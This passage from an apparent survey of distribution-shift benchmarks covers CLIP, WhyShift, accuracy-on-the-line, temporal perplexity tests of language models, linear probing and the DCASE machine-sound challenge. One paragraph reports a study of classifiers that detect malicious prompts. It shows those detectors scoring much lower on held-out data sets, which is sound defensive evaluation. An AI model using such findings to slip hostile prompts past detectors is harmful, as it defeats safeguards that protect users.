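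As a harder test, Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and applied it to 33 other data sets. They scored each data set's distance from ImageNet using both its images and its class names. Fine-tuning helped less on more distant data sets, with a correlation of −0.76. The correlation was −0.61 using only the class names and −0.10 using only the images. Much of the measured difficulty therefore seems to come from unfamiliar classes, which is a different problem from recognising familiar classes in a new style.

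Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget the styles in DomainNet. They trained it so that a classifier could not distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, while continuing ordinary training on other captioned images. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, and average accuracy on the 33 other data sets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%. Ordinary training on the same captioned images reduced that average only to 49.7%, so the procedure may have removed general skills along with the targeted styles. The result therefore does not show how much of CLIP's performance comes from contamination. An earlier experiment that Son and colleagues cite provides more direct evidence. When researchers retrained CLIP only on natural images, its OOD performance fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet alone.

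### When the link between inputs and labels changes

Colored MNIST is unusual in DomainBed because its shift changes P(y | x). Such shifts may be common in tabular data about people. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang et al., 2023) introduced WhyShift, a benchmark of five tabular data sets built from US census and traffic records. One task is to predict from census answers whether a person earns more than $50,000. A model trained on data from California does worse on data from Puerto Rico, partly because people with similar education and jobs earn different amounts there. The data does not include the economic conditions that would explain the difference.

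Liu and colleagues split each drop in accuracy into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in P(y | x). They examined 169 pairs of source and target domains where accuracy fell by more than eight points. In 87% of these pairs, the change in P(y | x) accounted for more than half of the drop, although the paper's introduction gives the share as 80%.

This matters for benchmarks because findings made under covariate shift may not hold under other kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, a single model can in principle be right in every domain. But if people with the same census answers have different incomes in two places, a model that receives only those answers has to do worse in one place to do better in the other. Liu and colleagues also found that the ranking of the methods they tested changed from one shift to another, so the best method on one data set was not a safe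 choice for the next. They found that even a small amount of labelled target data helped considerably.

The finding applies less to image benchmarks. Liu and colleagues themselves argue that strong changes in P(y | x) are less likely in images, because people assign the labels from the same picture that the model receives.

### Does ID accuracy predict OOD accuracy?

Training-domain validation is a good selection rule if the model with the best ID accuracy also has the best OOD accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy and fitted a line of the form

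Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, mapping 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2. For example, with a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 84% ID accuracy would have 69% OOD accuracy, and one with 97.7% would have 93%.

The line often fit very closely. R², the share of the variation it explained, was 0.996 between ImageNet and a newly collected version of its test set, and 0.984 for the satellite images in WILDS. Changing the hyperparameters, training time or amount of training data mostly moved a model along the line.

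Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. For the wildlife photographs in WILDS, R² was 0.881 for pretrained models but 0.536 for models trained from scratch. On the tumour data, ID accuracy was almost useless for choosing among the best models, because models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

Later work found more exceptions. In WhyShift, R² was 0.84 for an artificial covariate shift from younger to older people, but 0.19 for the move from California to Puerto Rico. The strength of the change in P(y | x) does not fully determine the fit. A shift in taxi data due entirely to P(y | x) gave 0.51, while a shift in accident data that was 60% due to P(y | x) gave only 0.04. But on TableShift, another tabular benchmark, Gardner and colleagues found that ID and OOD accuracy rose together roughly linearly. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in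 *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative, so that models with better ID accuracy do worse on shifted data.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the positive correlation results from poorly designed test sets. These benchmarks should reveal whether a model relies on spurious correlations, which are shortcuts that hold in the training data but not in general. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a model trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow. If the cows in the OOD test set also stand on grass, a model that uses this shortcut scores well on both the in-distribution and OOD tests. According to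 a theoretical condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), a suitable test needs OOD data in which the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses or becomes much weaker.

A test set may contain some such cases and still show a positive correlation overall. Suppose that 90% of the OOD photographs show cows on grass and 10% show cows on sand. A model that recognises the animal's shape is right on 80% of each group. A model that relies on grass is right on 95% of the grass photographs and 30% of the sand photographs, so its overall accuracy is higher, at 88.5%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that widely used benchmarks contain hidden groups of this kind. They found these groups by searching the OOD data for coherent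 subsets where ID accuracy no longer predicts OOD accuracy.

Whether the criticism applies depends on what a benchmark is for. Miller and colleagues measured how accuracy changes under particular shifts. Their results remain valid for users who face similar shifts, but do not show that models avoid shortcuts. A subset found by searching for failures proves that the failures exist, but a user would also need to know how often such cases occur in practice.

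### Two studies from 2026

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies DomainBed's approach to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares nine methods, including ERM, on six data sets for recognising actions, diagnosing motor faults and judging sentiment. The study tried each method with its default hyperparameters and ten random alternatives, and selected among them by training-domain validation. It trained 7,402 networks in total.

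Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM. This fits their sentiment results, where the best method reached 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but it fits less well with their results for motor faults under new operating conditions (78.2% against 69.9%) and kitchen videos with sound (64.9% against 59.8%). These margins are somewhat inflated, because picking the best of eight methods by its test score is a form of test-domain selection. The best method also changed with the task. MBCD, which did best on the kitchen videos, did worse than ERM on the motor faults.

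In the same study, web-scale pretraining helped much more with some shifts than with others. On videos of people, animals and cartoon characters performing the same actions, CLIP reached 91.1% without any training on the task, while the best specialised method using video and sound reached 71.0%. On the kitchen videos, CLIP reached only 33.0%, far below ERM.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which are inputs meant to make a language model misbehave. The classifiers used a language model's internal activations as features, and the data came from 18 existing data sets. Under standard cross-validation, which mixes samples from every data set into both the training and test parts, a simple classifier reached an AUROC of 99.6%. When Fomin instead held out one whole data set at a time and trained on the others, the AUROC fell to 91.2%. Across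 four language models, the difference was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

The likely cause is that a classifier can learn to recognise which data set a prompt came from. Several data sets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so knowing the source of a prompt was enough to label it. A separate classifier identified the source with 96.6% accuracy. The gap was still 12.5 points in accuracy on five data sets that contained both kinds of prompt, so the one-sided data sets do not fully explain it.

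Fomin's comparison also involved a small model-selection choice, because activations could be taken from different layers of the language model. One of the middle-to-late layers gave 82.3% accuracy on the held-out data sets, and the final layer gave 81.8%. Fomin reported the final layer's accuracy as the main result because that layer was the usual default, and using it avoided choosing a layer by its score on the test data.

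## Language models and learned representations: measuring shift without task labels

The supervised benchmarks above compare a model's answers with labels. A model trained without labels often gives no answers that can be checked this way, so a benchmark has to score something else. One option is to score the model's performance on its training task with new data. This suits language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, because the text supplies the correct word. Another option is to train a small classifier on the model's learned features and test the classifier, although this requires labels.

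### Perplexity on later text

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of N words w₁, …, w_N, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely words.

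In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) used perplexity to test whether language models get worse on text written after their training period. They trained a model on documents dated up to September 2017 and tested it on 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019, 1,000 from each month. They call this a time-stratified split.

A rise in perplexity over the test months would not prove that the model was out of date, because the text may have become harder to predict. Some months have longer documents, for example, which raise perplexity. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore trained a control model with the same architecture and the same amount of text, but included documents from 2018 and 2019 that were not in the test set. They tested both models on the same documents, so harder text should raise perplexity for both. Koh and colleagues recommend the same kind of comparison for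 labelled data.

| Text | Share of control's training text from 2018–2019 | Perplexity of control | Perplexity of time-stratified model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.34% |
| News (CustomNews, a larger collection) | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.04% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.90% |

The gap between the two models widened over the test period in all three collections. The same pattern appeared in earlier test years and in German news, where the overall gap was 15.23%. The sizes of the gaps are hard to compare across collections because the control models saw very different amounts of recent text. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to the rapid recent growth of two of the collections.

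The averages also hide large differences between words. Performance fell fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words, such as "Novichok", that were common in the WMT test documents but absent or much rarer in the training text. The time-stratified model's perplexity was about 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document and 76 the second time, if the first occurrence was still in the text available to the model, which could then copy it.

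Increasing the model's parameters from 287 million to 448 million lowered perplexity by 5.5%, but the gap grew just as fast. By late 2019, the smaller control model did better than the larger outdated one.

Continued training helped more. In dynamic evaluation, a form of test-time adaptation, the model trains on the test documents in chronological order as it is evaluated on them. This reduced perplexity on the new words from 110 to 66, but only from 22.45 to 22.17 on all words in the WMT news. On the scientific abstracts, perplexity fell from 23.07 to 20.98, below the control's 21.38, but the control did not adapt this way, so that comparison favours the updated model. Dynamic evaluation also made the model worse on older text.

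### What perplexity means for users

Users cannot tell from perplexity which applications will perform worse, so Lazaridou and colleagues also tested models on two tasks with known answers. The first was to name, from memory, the holders of government offices in 2019. The 438 questions covered 22 offices in 11 countries. Accuracy fell substantially as the gap between the end of the training text and 2019 grew.

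The second task was reading comprehension, where the model receives a news article with each question. On 10,000 questions from 2009, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and one trained on text up to the end of 2009 both reached an F1 of 0.47. This suggests that outdated training matters less when the input contains the answer. The evidence is limited because the older model was only one year out of date, compared with seven years for some models in the first task.

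### Later tests of change over time

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to 114 monthly snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024. The benchmark scores models that receive one month of text at a time. It separately scores Wikipedia facts that changed and facts that stayed the same, so researchers can distinguish failure to learn new facts from forgetting old ones. To prevent information from later months leaking into earlier ones, Li and colleagues left out a standard quality filter trained on text from all months. They also tuned hyperparameters on the first ten months only.

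Mixing old text into each update was essential for maintaining performance on older web pages, but could hurt performance on fast-changing subjects such as the programming library PyTorch. A single average over all periods would hide this trade-off.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model on each year of three large web collections. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, their measure is the excess loss

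ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Subtracting L(t, t) corrects for how hard the text of year t is to predict. The loss here is the logarithm of perplexity, so exp(ΔL) is the ratio of two models' perplexities on the same text. An excess loss of 0.15, for instance, means perplexity is about 16% higher.

Excess loss grew steadily with the gap between the two years, and models did worse on later text than on earlier text. Part of the shift comes from how the text was collected. All three collections come from Common Crawl, a web archive that widened its coverage in 2017, and the number of websites in them doubled or tripled. A model can therefore look outdated partly because the archive started crawling different sites.

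These comparisons require training a second model, which outsiders cannot do for a commercial language model. They can only compare its scores on material from before and after its training cutoff, and such comparisons have several weaknesses:

- The cutoff may be uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that training cutoffs often differ considerably from release dates and that a model can have several partial cutoffs. Measuring perplexity also requires access to the model's probabilities.
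- The material may change in difficulty. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of human-written puzzles, reports scores for puzzles posted after a cutoff date but warns that these cannot separate exposure during training from a change in puzzle difficulty.
- The result can depend on how researchers write the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) made two tests from the same scientific papers. Scores mostly fell after the cutoff when models had to fill in missing phrases, but not when they answered questions that a language model had written from the papers.

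Whether a model does better or worse on later data can depend on the task. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on material from different years, and both did worse on later years when predicting scientific citations but better when answering questions about news.

### A linear classifier as a measuring instrument

Image models trained without labels usually produce features, which are lists of numbers that represent an image. Researchers commonly test these features with linear probing, which trains only a final linear classifier on labelled images.

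In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) used this method to compare ordinary supervised training with four kinds of autoencoder and three self-supervised methods, which train a network to give similar features to two distorted versions of the same image. They expected training without labels to be more robust, because a supervised network can stop learning once it finds one feature that predicts the label, even a shortcut, while the other methods have to represent more of the image.

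The result depends on which data the classifier is fitted to. The usual choice is ID data, but then a poor score under shift has two possible causes. The features may lack the necessary information, or the classifier may have learned to use the wrong part of it. To separate these, Shi and colleagues trained every network on ID data and then fitted two classifiers, one to ID data and one to a small amount of labelled OOD data. They split the usual drop in accuracy as follows:

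ID accuracy − OOD accuracy with ID classifier = b + s

b = OOD accuracy with OOD classifier − OOD accuracy with ID classifier

s = ID accuracy − OOD accuracy with OOD classifier

b is the part of the drop that refitting the classifier removes, and s is the part that remains. For SimCLR, one of the self-supervised methods, ID accuracy on the tumour data from WILDS was 93.1%. OOD accuracy was 84.4% with the ID classifier and 92.7% with the OOD classifier, so b was 8.3 points and s was 0.4 points.

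The table shows average OOD accuracy in percent for each type of feature. The first figure in each cell is for the ID classifier, obtained by subtracting the reported b, and the second is for the OOD classifier.

| Task | Self-supervised | Autoencoder | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph paired with a digit | 51.3 → 86.1 | 50.6 → 79.9 | 50.7 → 51.5 |
| Shape of a coloured figure | 33.4 → 82.7 | 33.4 → 52.5 | 33.3 → 44.0 |
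| Tumour in tissue | 81.0 → 89.8 | 55.2 → 86.9 | 79.4 → 86.8 |
| Land use, worst region | 22.3 → 29.6 | 15.5 → 22.8 | 28.7 → 35.6 |

The first two tasks are artificial. In the first, each image combines a digit with a photograph of a car or a plane. During training, the digit 0 always appears with a car and 1 with a plane, so a model can ignore the photograph. In the OOD data, the pairing is random. With the ID classifier, all three types of feature give roughly 50% accuracy, which is chance, so the usual test would rate them as equally bad. The OOD classifier shows that the self-supervised and autoencoder features still contain information about the photograph, while a linear classifier can extract almost none from the supervised features. The second task has a similar shortcut, because colour perfectly predicts shape during training. Chance accuracy on this task is 33%.

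The advantage is much less clear on the real data. Self-supervised features led by three points on the tumour data, where results varied by one to three points between runs. On the land-use data, supervised features led by six points with either classifier. Shi and colleagues conclude that self-supervised accuracy was "comparable, if not better" in all experiments, but the land-use result does not support this.

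They also emphasise that s was much smaller for self-supervised features on land use, at 9.1 points compared with 37.7 for supervised features. However, the supervised features started from a much higher ID accuracy and still had higher OOD accuracy. Autoencoders had the smallest s, at 5.0 points, but also the lowest accuracy, so their small drop is of little use to someone who needs correct answers in the new region.

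To link the artificial and real tasks, Shi and colleagues also selected training images from the tumour data so that the hospital predicted the label perfectly. OOD accuracy was then 73.4% for supervised features, 80.9% for self-supervised features and 83.1% for autoencoder features. Training without labels therefore seems to help most when the training data contain a strong shortcut.

### Labels return with the classifier

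Fitting the classifier to OOD data shows only whether a linear classifier can extract useful information from the features once labels from the new domain are available, which is less than most users want to know. For the tumour and land-use data, Shi and colleagues fitted the classifier on 10% of the target test set and scored it on the rest. They also chose hyperparameters and checkpoints using labelled OOD validation data. Their scores therefore do not measure how a system would perform at a new hospital without labels, and they should not be ranked against ordinary WILDS results. In WILDS 2.0, by contrast, models pretrained without labels learned the final task from labelled source data.

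Researchers also use classifiers trained on in-distribution (ID) data. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) fits a linear classifier to ordinary ImageNet photographs and scores it on sketches and other shifted versions of ImageNet. This is closer to how a model is used in a new domain without labels, but a low score can again come from weaknesses in the features, the classifier or both.

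Results also depend on which layer the features come from. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports that features from a network's final layers deteriorate more than those from intermediate layers when the test data differ from the pretraining data. A low score for the final layer may therefore underestimate what the network has learned.

Nearest-neighbour scoring gives each test image the label of the training image with the most similar features, so it doesn't require fitting a classifier. With this method, *Scaling Channel-Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) found self-supervised features for microscope images substantially more robust to domain shift than supervised ones, although one of its self-supervised models did worse than supervised baselines at locating proteins in cells. The method still needs labels for the training images, and for the test images to check the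 predictions.

### Measuring how far the features move

*Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (Alvandi and Rezaei, 2025) studies how far features move under a shift. Contrastive learning is a form of self-supervised learning that brings the features of similar images together and pushes those of other images apart. If μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in the pretraining data and μ′_c its average in the shifted data, the class has moved by δ_c = μ_c − μ′_c.

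The analysis compares the score of an image's correct class with that of another class. If no feature vector is longer than R and no class average moves by more than ε, the shift can change the difference between the two scores by at most 2Rε, with each class average contributing at most Rε. For common loss functions, the effect on the loss is therefore at most proportional to ε.

Alvandi and Rezaei trained a network on CIFAR-10 without labels and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same kinds of image with 15 types of corruption at five severity levels. They assigned each corrupted image to a class using the class averages of the clean images. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the average distance between clean and corrupted class averages grew.

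This correlation does not show that movement of the averages caused the errors, because stronger corruption may also blur the boundaries between classes. The experiment also has the problem that Shi and colleagues identified. Its classifier was built from clean data, so recalculating the class averages from the corrupted images, which requires labels, might recover some of the lost accuracy.

### Density estimation and clustering

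Density estimation means learning a probability distribution from samples. Language models do this for text, so the time-stratified tests also test density estimation under shift. The same approach can be used for anomaly detection. In the AnoShift benchmark, a masked language model, which predicts hidden parts of its input, scores network traffic.

Clustering, the grouping of similar samples without labels, lacks such a built-in score. In a second experiment, Alvandi and Rezaei clustered the features of CIFAR-10 images into ten groups and treated each group as a class. Accuracy again fell as the averages moved. However, they matched the groups to the true classes and scored classification accuracy, so the experiment did not test whether the clustering remained good under shift. A benchmark for clustering under shift would have to specify whether shifted samples belong in an existing group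 or a new one.

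## DCASE Task 2: detecting faulty machines by sound under changed conditions

Unlike clustering, anomaly detection has a right answer for every test sample, provided that researchers know which samples are faulty. They can ensure this by damaging some machines on purpose. Task 2 of the annual DCASE challenge (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) has tested detectors this way since 2020. Teams receive sound recordings of machines in good condition, build a detector and submit an anomaly score for each test recording.

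Since 2021, some test recordings have come from changed conditions, such as a different motor speed. No other shift benchmark for unsupervised anomaly detection appears to have run as long. Kawaguchi, Imoto and colleagues (2021), in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2021 Challenge Task 2*, call that year's edition the first benchmark task for domain shift in anomalous sound detection. The 2021 task came a year before AnoShift, a network-traffic benchmark whose creators also claim to have been first.

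The organisers have changed the rules almost every year, usually because an earlier edition assumed something that may not hold in a factory.

| Year | Normal target clips for training | Domain of test clips | Machine types in the final test | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No shift | No shift | Same as in development | |
| 2021 | 3 per section | Known | Same as in development | |
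| 2022 | 10 per section | Unknown | Same as in development | One threshold for both domains |
| 2023 | 10 per machine type | Unknown | New | Only one section per machine type |
| 2024 | 10 per machine type | Unknown | New | Operating conditions hidden for some machines |
| 2025 | 10 per machine type | Unknown | New | Extra clips of clean machine sound or of noise alone |
| 2026 | 10 per machine type | Unknown | New | Second microphone farther from the machine |

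### Known domains and a threshold for each

The 2020 edition drew 117 entries from 40 teams. It had no domain shift and tested whether detectors could recognise unfamiliar faults.

Kawaguchi and colleagues use a conveyor belt to illustrate the problem added in 2021. Its motor runs at 300 to 400 rotations per minute in summer, when the factory records the training data, and at 100 to 200 in winter, when demand for the product drops. A healthy motor running at 100 rotations per minute makes a sound that is absent from the training data, so the detector may report a fault.

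The data came from seven types of toy and real machines, including fans, pumps and valves. The data for each type was divided into several sections, each with its own source and target domains. For training, each section had around 1,000 ten-second clips of normal operation from the source domain and three from the target domain. The organisers mixed the machine sounds with noise from real factories, so they knew exactly what had changed between the domains. However, the shifts are less natural than those in WILDS, and faults from deliberate damage may differ from those caused by ordinary wear.

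In 2021, teams knew the domain of every test clip, so they could use a separate model and threshold for each domain. Kawaguchi and colleagues expected domain adaptation to be the main technique, but the winning team performed very well in the target domain without adapting its system to it. The system combined several detectors, which Kawaguchi and colleagues suspect is why it worked in both domains.

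### One threshold for both domains

Dohi, Imoto and colleagues (2022), in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2022 Challenge Task 2*, questioned the previous year's assumptions that someone has already noticed the shift and that shifts are rare enough for the model to adapt each time. Background noise depends on everything else in the factory, so it can change without anyone noticing. A machine's speed or load is easier to track, but it may change too often for repeated adaptation. Maintenance can also alter a machine's sound, and a factory may use many microphones from different manufacturers.

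In 2022, the test clips came without domain labels, and a detector had to use the same threshold for all of them. Each section had 990 normal training clips from the source domain and 10 from the target domain, with notes on conditions such as the machine's speed. Its test data had 100 normal and 100 anomalous clips, each split evenly between the two domains.

### Comparing normal clips with anomalies from both domains

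The scoring changed together with the rules. In 2021, the organisers calculated AUROC within each domain, comparing target anomalies only with normal target clips. Since 2022, they have compared the normal clips of one domain with the anomalies of both. For domain d, the formula is

AUROC_d = 1 / (N_d⁻ · N⁺) · Σᵢ Σⱼ H(A(xⱼ⁺) − A(xᵢ⁻))

Here A is the anomaly score, i runs over the N_d⁻ normal clips of domain d, and j runs over all N⁺ anomalous clips of the section. H is 1 if the difference is positive and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as an error.

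For example, suppose a detector gives two normal source clips scores of 1 and 2, and two normal target clips scores of 5 and 6. It gives a source anomaly 4 and a target anomaly 8.

| Comparison | Normal scores | Anomaly scores | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the source domain | 1, 2 | 4 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Within the target domain | 5, 6 | 8 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| DCASE source score | 1, 2 | 4, 8 | 4 of 4 | 100% |
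| DCASE target score | 5, 6 | 4, 8 | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| All clips pooled | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 4, 8 | 6 of 8 | 75% |

This detector gets a perfect score under the 2021 rules, and a factory that always knew the domain could use a threshold of 3 for the source and 7 for the target. No single threshold works for both domains, because one low enough to catch the source anomaly at 4 also flags both normal target clips. The newer target score of 50% reflects this failure.

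The pooled AUROC follows from the two domain scores:

pooled AUROC = (N_s⁻ · AUROC_s + N_t⁻ · AUROC_t) / (N_s⁻ + N_t⁻)

If both domains have the same number of normal clips, this is the mean of the two scores. Dohi and colleagues call it the sum, which must be a mistake, since the sum in the example would be 150%.

A detector that assigns random scores can also get a target score of 50%. When each domain supplies half of the anomalies, the target score is the average of how well target anomalies rank above normal target clips and how well source anomalies rank above those same clips. In the example, these are 100% and 0%, while the random detector gets 50% for both. The detector in the example needs only a correction to its scores in the target domain, whereas the random one is useless, so it would help to add a within-domain AUROC to the official results to distinguish them.

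### Partial AUROC and the official score

A detector that often raises false alarms loses its users' trust. The organisers therefore also calculate a partial AUROC, which covers only the part of the curve where the detector flags at most a share p of the normal clips:

pAUROC = 1 / (⌊p · N⁻⌋ · N⁺) · Σᵢ Σⱼ H(A(xⱼ⁺) − A(xᵢ⁻))

The formula has the same form as before, but i now runs only over the ⌊p · N⁻⌋ normal clips with the highest scores across both domains. DCASE uses p = 0.1, so with 100 normal clips in a section, the partial AUROC compares the anomalies with the ten normal clips that look most anomalous. If a shift raises the scores of normal target clips, they will make up most of those ten.

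The published values seem to use a different scale from this formula. Random scores would give about 5%, since a random anomaly outranks only a few of the highest-scoring normal clips, but weak systems in the challenge get about 50%. The published values fit a common rescaling that puts chance at 50% and a perfect result at 100%:

rescaled value = ½ · [1 + (p · v − p²/2) / (p − p²/2)]

where v is the value from the formula above. For p = 0.1, the lowest possible result is 47.37%. This is also the lowest partial AUROC of any team's best system on any machine in the 2025 test. On this scale, a partial AUROC of 60% corresponds to v = 24%. In other words, the detector catches on average about a quarter of the anomalies at false-alarm rates between 0% and 10%.

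The official score is the harmonic mean of the source AUROC, the target AUROC and the partial AUROC over all sections and machine types. A harmonic mean stays low if any component is low, so an excellent source result cannot easily make up for a poor target result. Teams also submit an alarm decision for every clip, but these decisions don't affect the ranking.

### The 2022 results

Dohi and colleagues supplied two baselines, one of which is an autoencoder. On section 02 of the toy car data, the autoencoder had a source AUROC of 98.84% and a target AUROC of 26.50%, averaged over five training runs. Its partial AUROC was 52.79%. The ordinary mean of these three figures is 59.4%, and the harmonic mean is 44.9%.

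The target figure of 26.50% is far below chance. A difference in score level between the domains, as in the example above, can explain only part of this. The target score averages two quantities that cannot be negative, so the AUROC within the target domain was at most 53%. Even with a separate threshold for target clips, the autoencoder would have done little better than guessing.

The autoencoder's target AUROC was below 50%, worse than chance, in 10 of 18 sections. This count excludes the bearing sections, for which the paper prints identical figures for both baselines, probably by mistake. The target AUROC also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points for the toy car section.

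The challenge drew 81 submissions from 31 teams. Among the ten best teams, official rank had a correlation of −0.033 with source AUROC and −0.862 with target AUROC. Because first place is rank 1, the second correlation means that teams with a higher target AUROC tended to place better. Dohi and colleagues conclude that handling the shift was the key to ranking well.

This is plausible, but the scoring probably contributed to the result. The official score is a harmonic mean that includes both AUROCs, and it is more sensitive to the lower one, which is usually the target AUROC. The calculation also includes only ten teams, all with high official scores. A team with a weak target result could enter this group only with strong results elsewhere, and this selection can hide a relationship between source AUROC and rank across all 31 teams.

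### Mixing domains or telling them apart

Dohi and colleagues divide the teams' ways of handling the shift into two groups. In one, domain mixing, teams tried to learn features that suit both domains. Some put source and target clips into the same training batches, while others used Mixup to blend the two. The target clips widen the range of sounds that the detector treats as normal.

Domain classification treats the domains separately. For example, the winning team calculated a test clip's anomaly score from its distances to the normal clips of each domain. The team did not need to know the clip's domain, because its nearest normal neighbours usually come from the same one. The teams in second to fifth place trained classifiers to recognise the domain or the operating conditions.

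Domain classification did better, especially on target clips. Dohi and colleagues suggest that a separate definition of normal for each domain is more precise than a shared one, and that the artificial blends may not have resembled real target sounds. The teams' systems differed in many other ways, so their results are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be.

The advantage could also disappear under a new shift. Dohi and colleagues point out that domain classification assumes the target clips in the training data cover every kind of target condition in the test data. If the factory later runs the machine at a third speed, a clip recorded at that speed belongs to neither known domain, and the classifier may assign it to the wrong one.

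### Are ten target clips compatible with domain generalisation?

Dohi and colleagues describe the 2022 task as domain generalisation because the detector does not adapt during testing and has no domain labels for the test clips. The term is looser here than in WILDS and DomainBed, because a DCASE team has ten normal training clips from the target domain.

Ten clips of ten seconds from the target domain amount to less than two minutes of sound, compared with almost three hours from the source domain. The teams in first and second place in 2023 still made good use of them, creating additional target samples with SMOTE, a method that interpolates between existing samples. One of that year's baselines also used the clips. It measured how unusual a reconstruction error was for each domain and took the smaller value as the score.

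The task is therefore better described as learning from very few target samples, with the domain unknown at test time. This is realistic, since a factory can often record a machine briefly in a new condition. But a high score does not show that a detector would work in an unrecorded condition. Testing that would require leaving out the ten clips or adding test clips from a third condition. Dohi and colleagues call for more research on completely unseen target data.

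### Machine types that are absent from development

Until 2022, teams received labelled test clips of the same machine types as in the final test, but from different sections. They could use the labelled anomalies to tune hyperparameters separately for each machine type, such as fans or valves. In *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2023 Challenge Task 2*, Dohi, Imoto and colleagues (2023) object that a customer with a new kind of machine often has no recorded faults to tune on.

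Many successful systems also depended on having several sections of each machine type. They used outlier exposure, in which a classifier learns to tell the sections apart and the sounds of other machines are used in place of real anomalies. If the classifier does not recognise a recording as coming from its own section, the recording gets a high anomaly score. A customer who owns only one machine of a given type cannot train such a classifier.

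The 2023 edition therefore provided only one section per machine type and used different types for development and the final test. For example, teams could develop their methods on fans, gearboxes and toy cars, but then had to apply them to vacuum cleaners, grinders and toy drones. The organisers call this the first-shot problem. Teams could still train a detector on 1,000 normal clips of each new machine, but the method and its settings had to carry over from the development machines. This resembles leave-one-domain-out cross-validation in DomainBed, with machine types in place of picture styles.

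The task became harder in 2023. In 2022, 22 of 31 teams beat the baselines, but in 2023 only 11 of 23 beat the simpler baseline and eight beat the stronger one. Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2024) note in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2024 Challenge Task 2* that even the 2023 winner did worse than the baseline on two machine types.

About half of the leading 20 teams in 2023 had a higher source AUROC on the new machines than on the development machines, but for most of them the target AUROC was lower on the new machines. So with plenty of training data, a method could carry over to a new type of machine, but its way of handling shifts often did not. According to Dohi and colleagues, the likely reason is that a change of speed or load affects each type of machine differently, so a technique that teams have optimised for one set of shifts may fail on another.

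The new machines do not seem to have been harder for detectors in general. According to Saengthong and Shinozaki (2026), *Sub-Band Spectral Matching with Localized Score Aggregation for Robust Anomalous Sound Detection*, the autoencoder baseline scored 56.9% on the development machines and 61.1% on the new ones. These figures combine both domains, so the target clips alone may still have been harder.

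The 2024 edition kept these rules, used nine further machine types, and withheld the notes on operating conditions for some machines. Many systems had learned their features by classifying these conditions. Where the notes are missing, a team can group the training clips by similarity and use the groups as substitute labels. Saengthong and Shinozaki list one system for which this raised the score on the new machines only from 65.6% to 66.0%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs.

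### High development scores and poor results in 2025

In *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2*, Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2025) addressed background noise. For each machine, teams received 100 additional clips that contained either the machine's clean sound or only noise. A factory could collect such clips by recording the machine while everything else is quiet, or the background noise while the machine is off.

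In DCASE's published results, the three best teams scored 61.63%, 61.57% and 61.20%. The better of two baselines scored 56.51%, and 20 of the 35 teams beat it. The winner's AUROC was 90.24% on a screw feeder but 44.35% on a toy remote-controlled car, where the baseline reached 55.67%.

The 2025 results also show how little a high score on the development machines can mean:

| System | Mean AUROC on seven development machines | Official score on new machines |
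|---|---|---|
| Winner (Wang_MYPS) | 62.7% | 61.6% |
| Kim_DAU | 78.0% | 49.0% |
| Emon_HDK | 84.1% | 45.2% |

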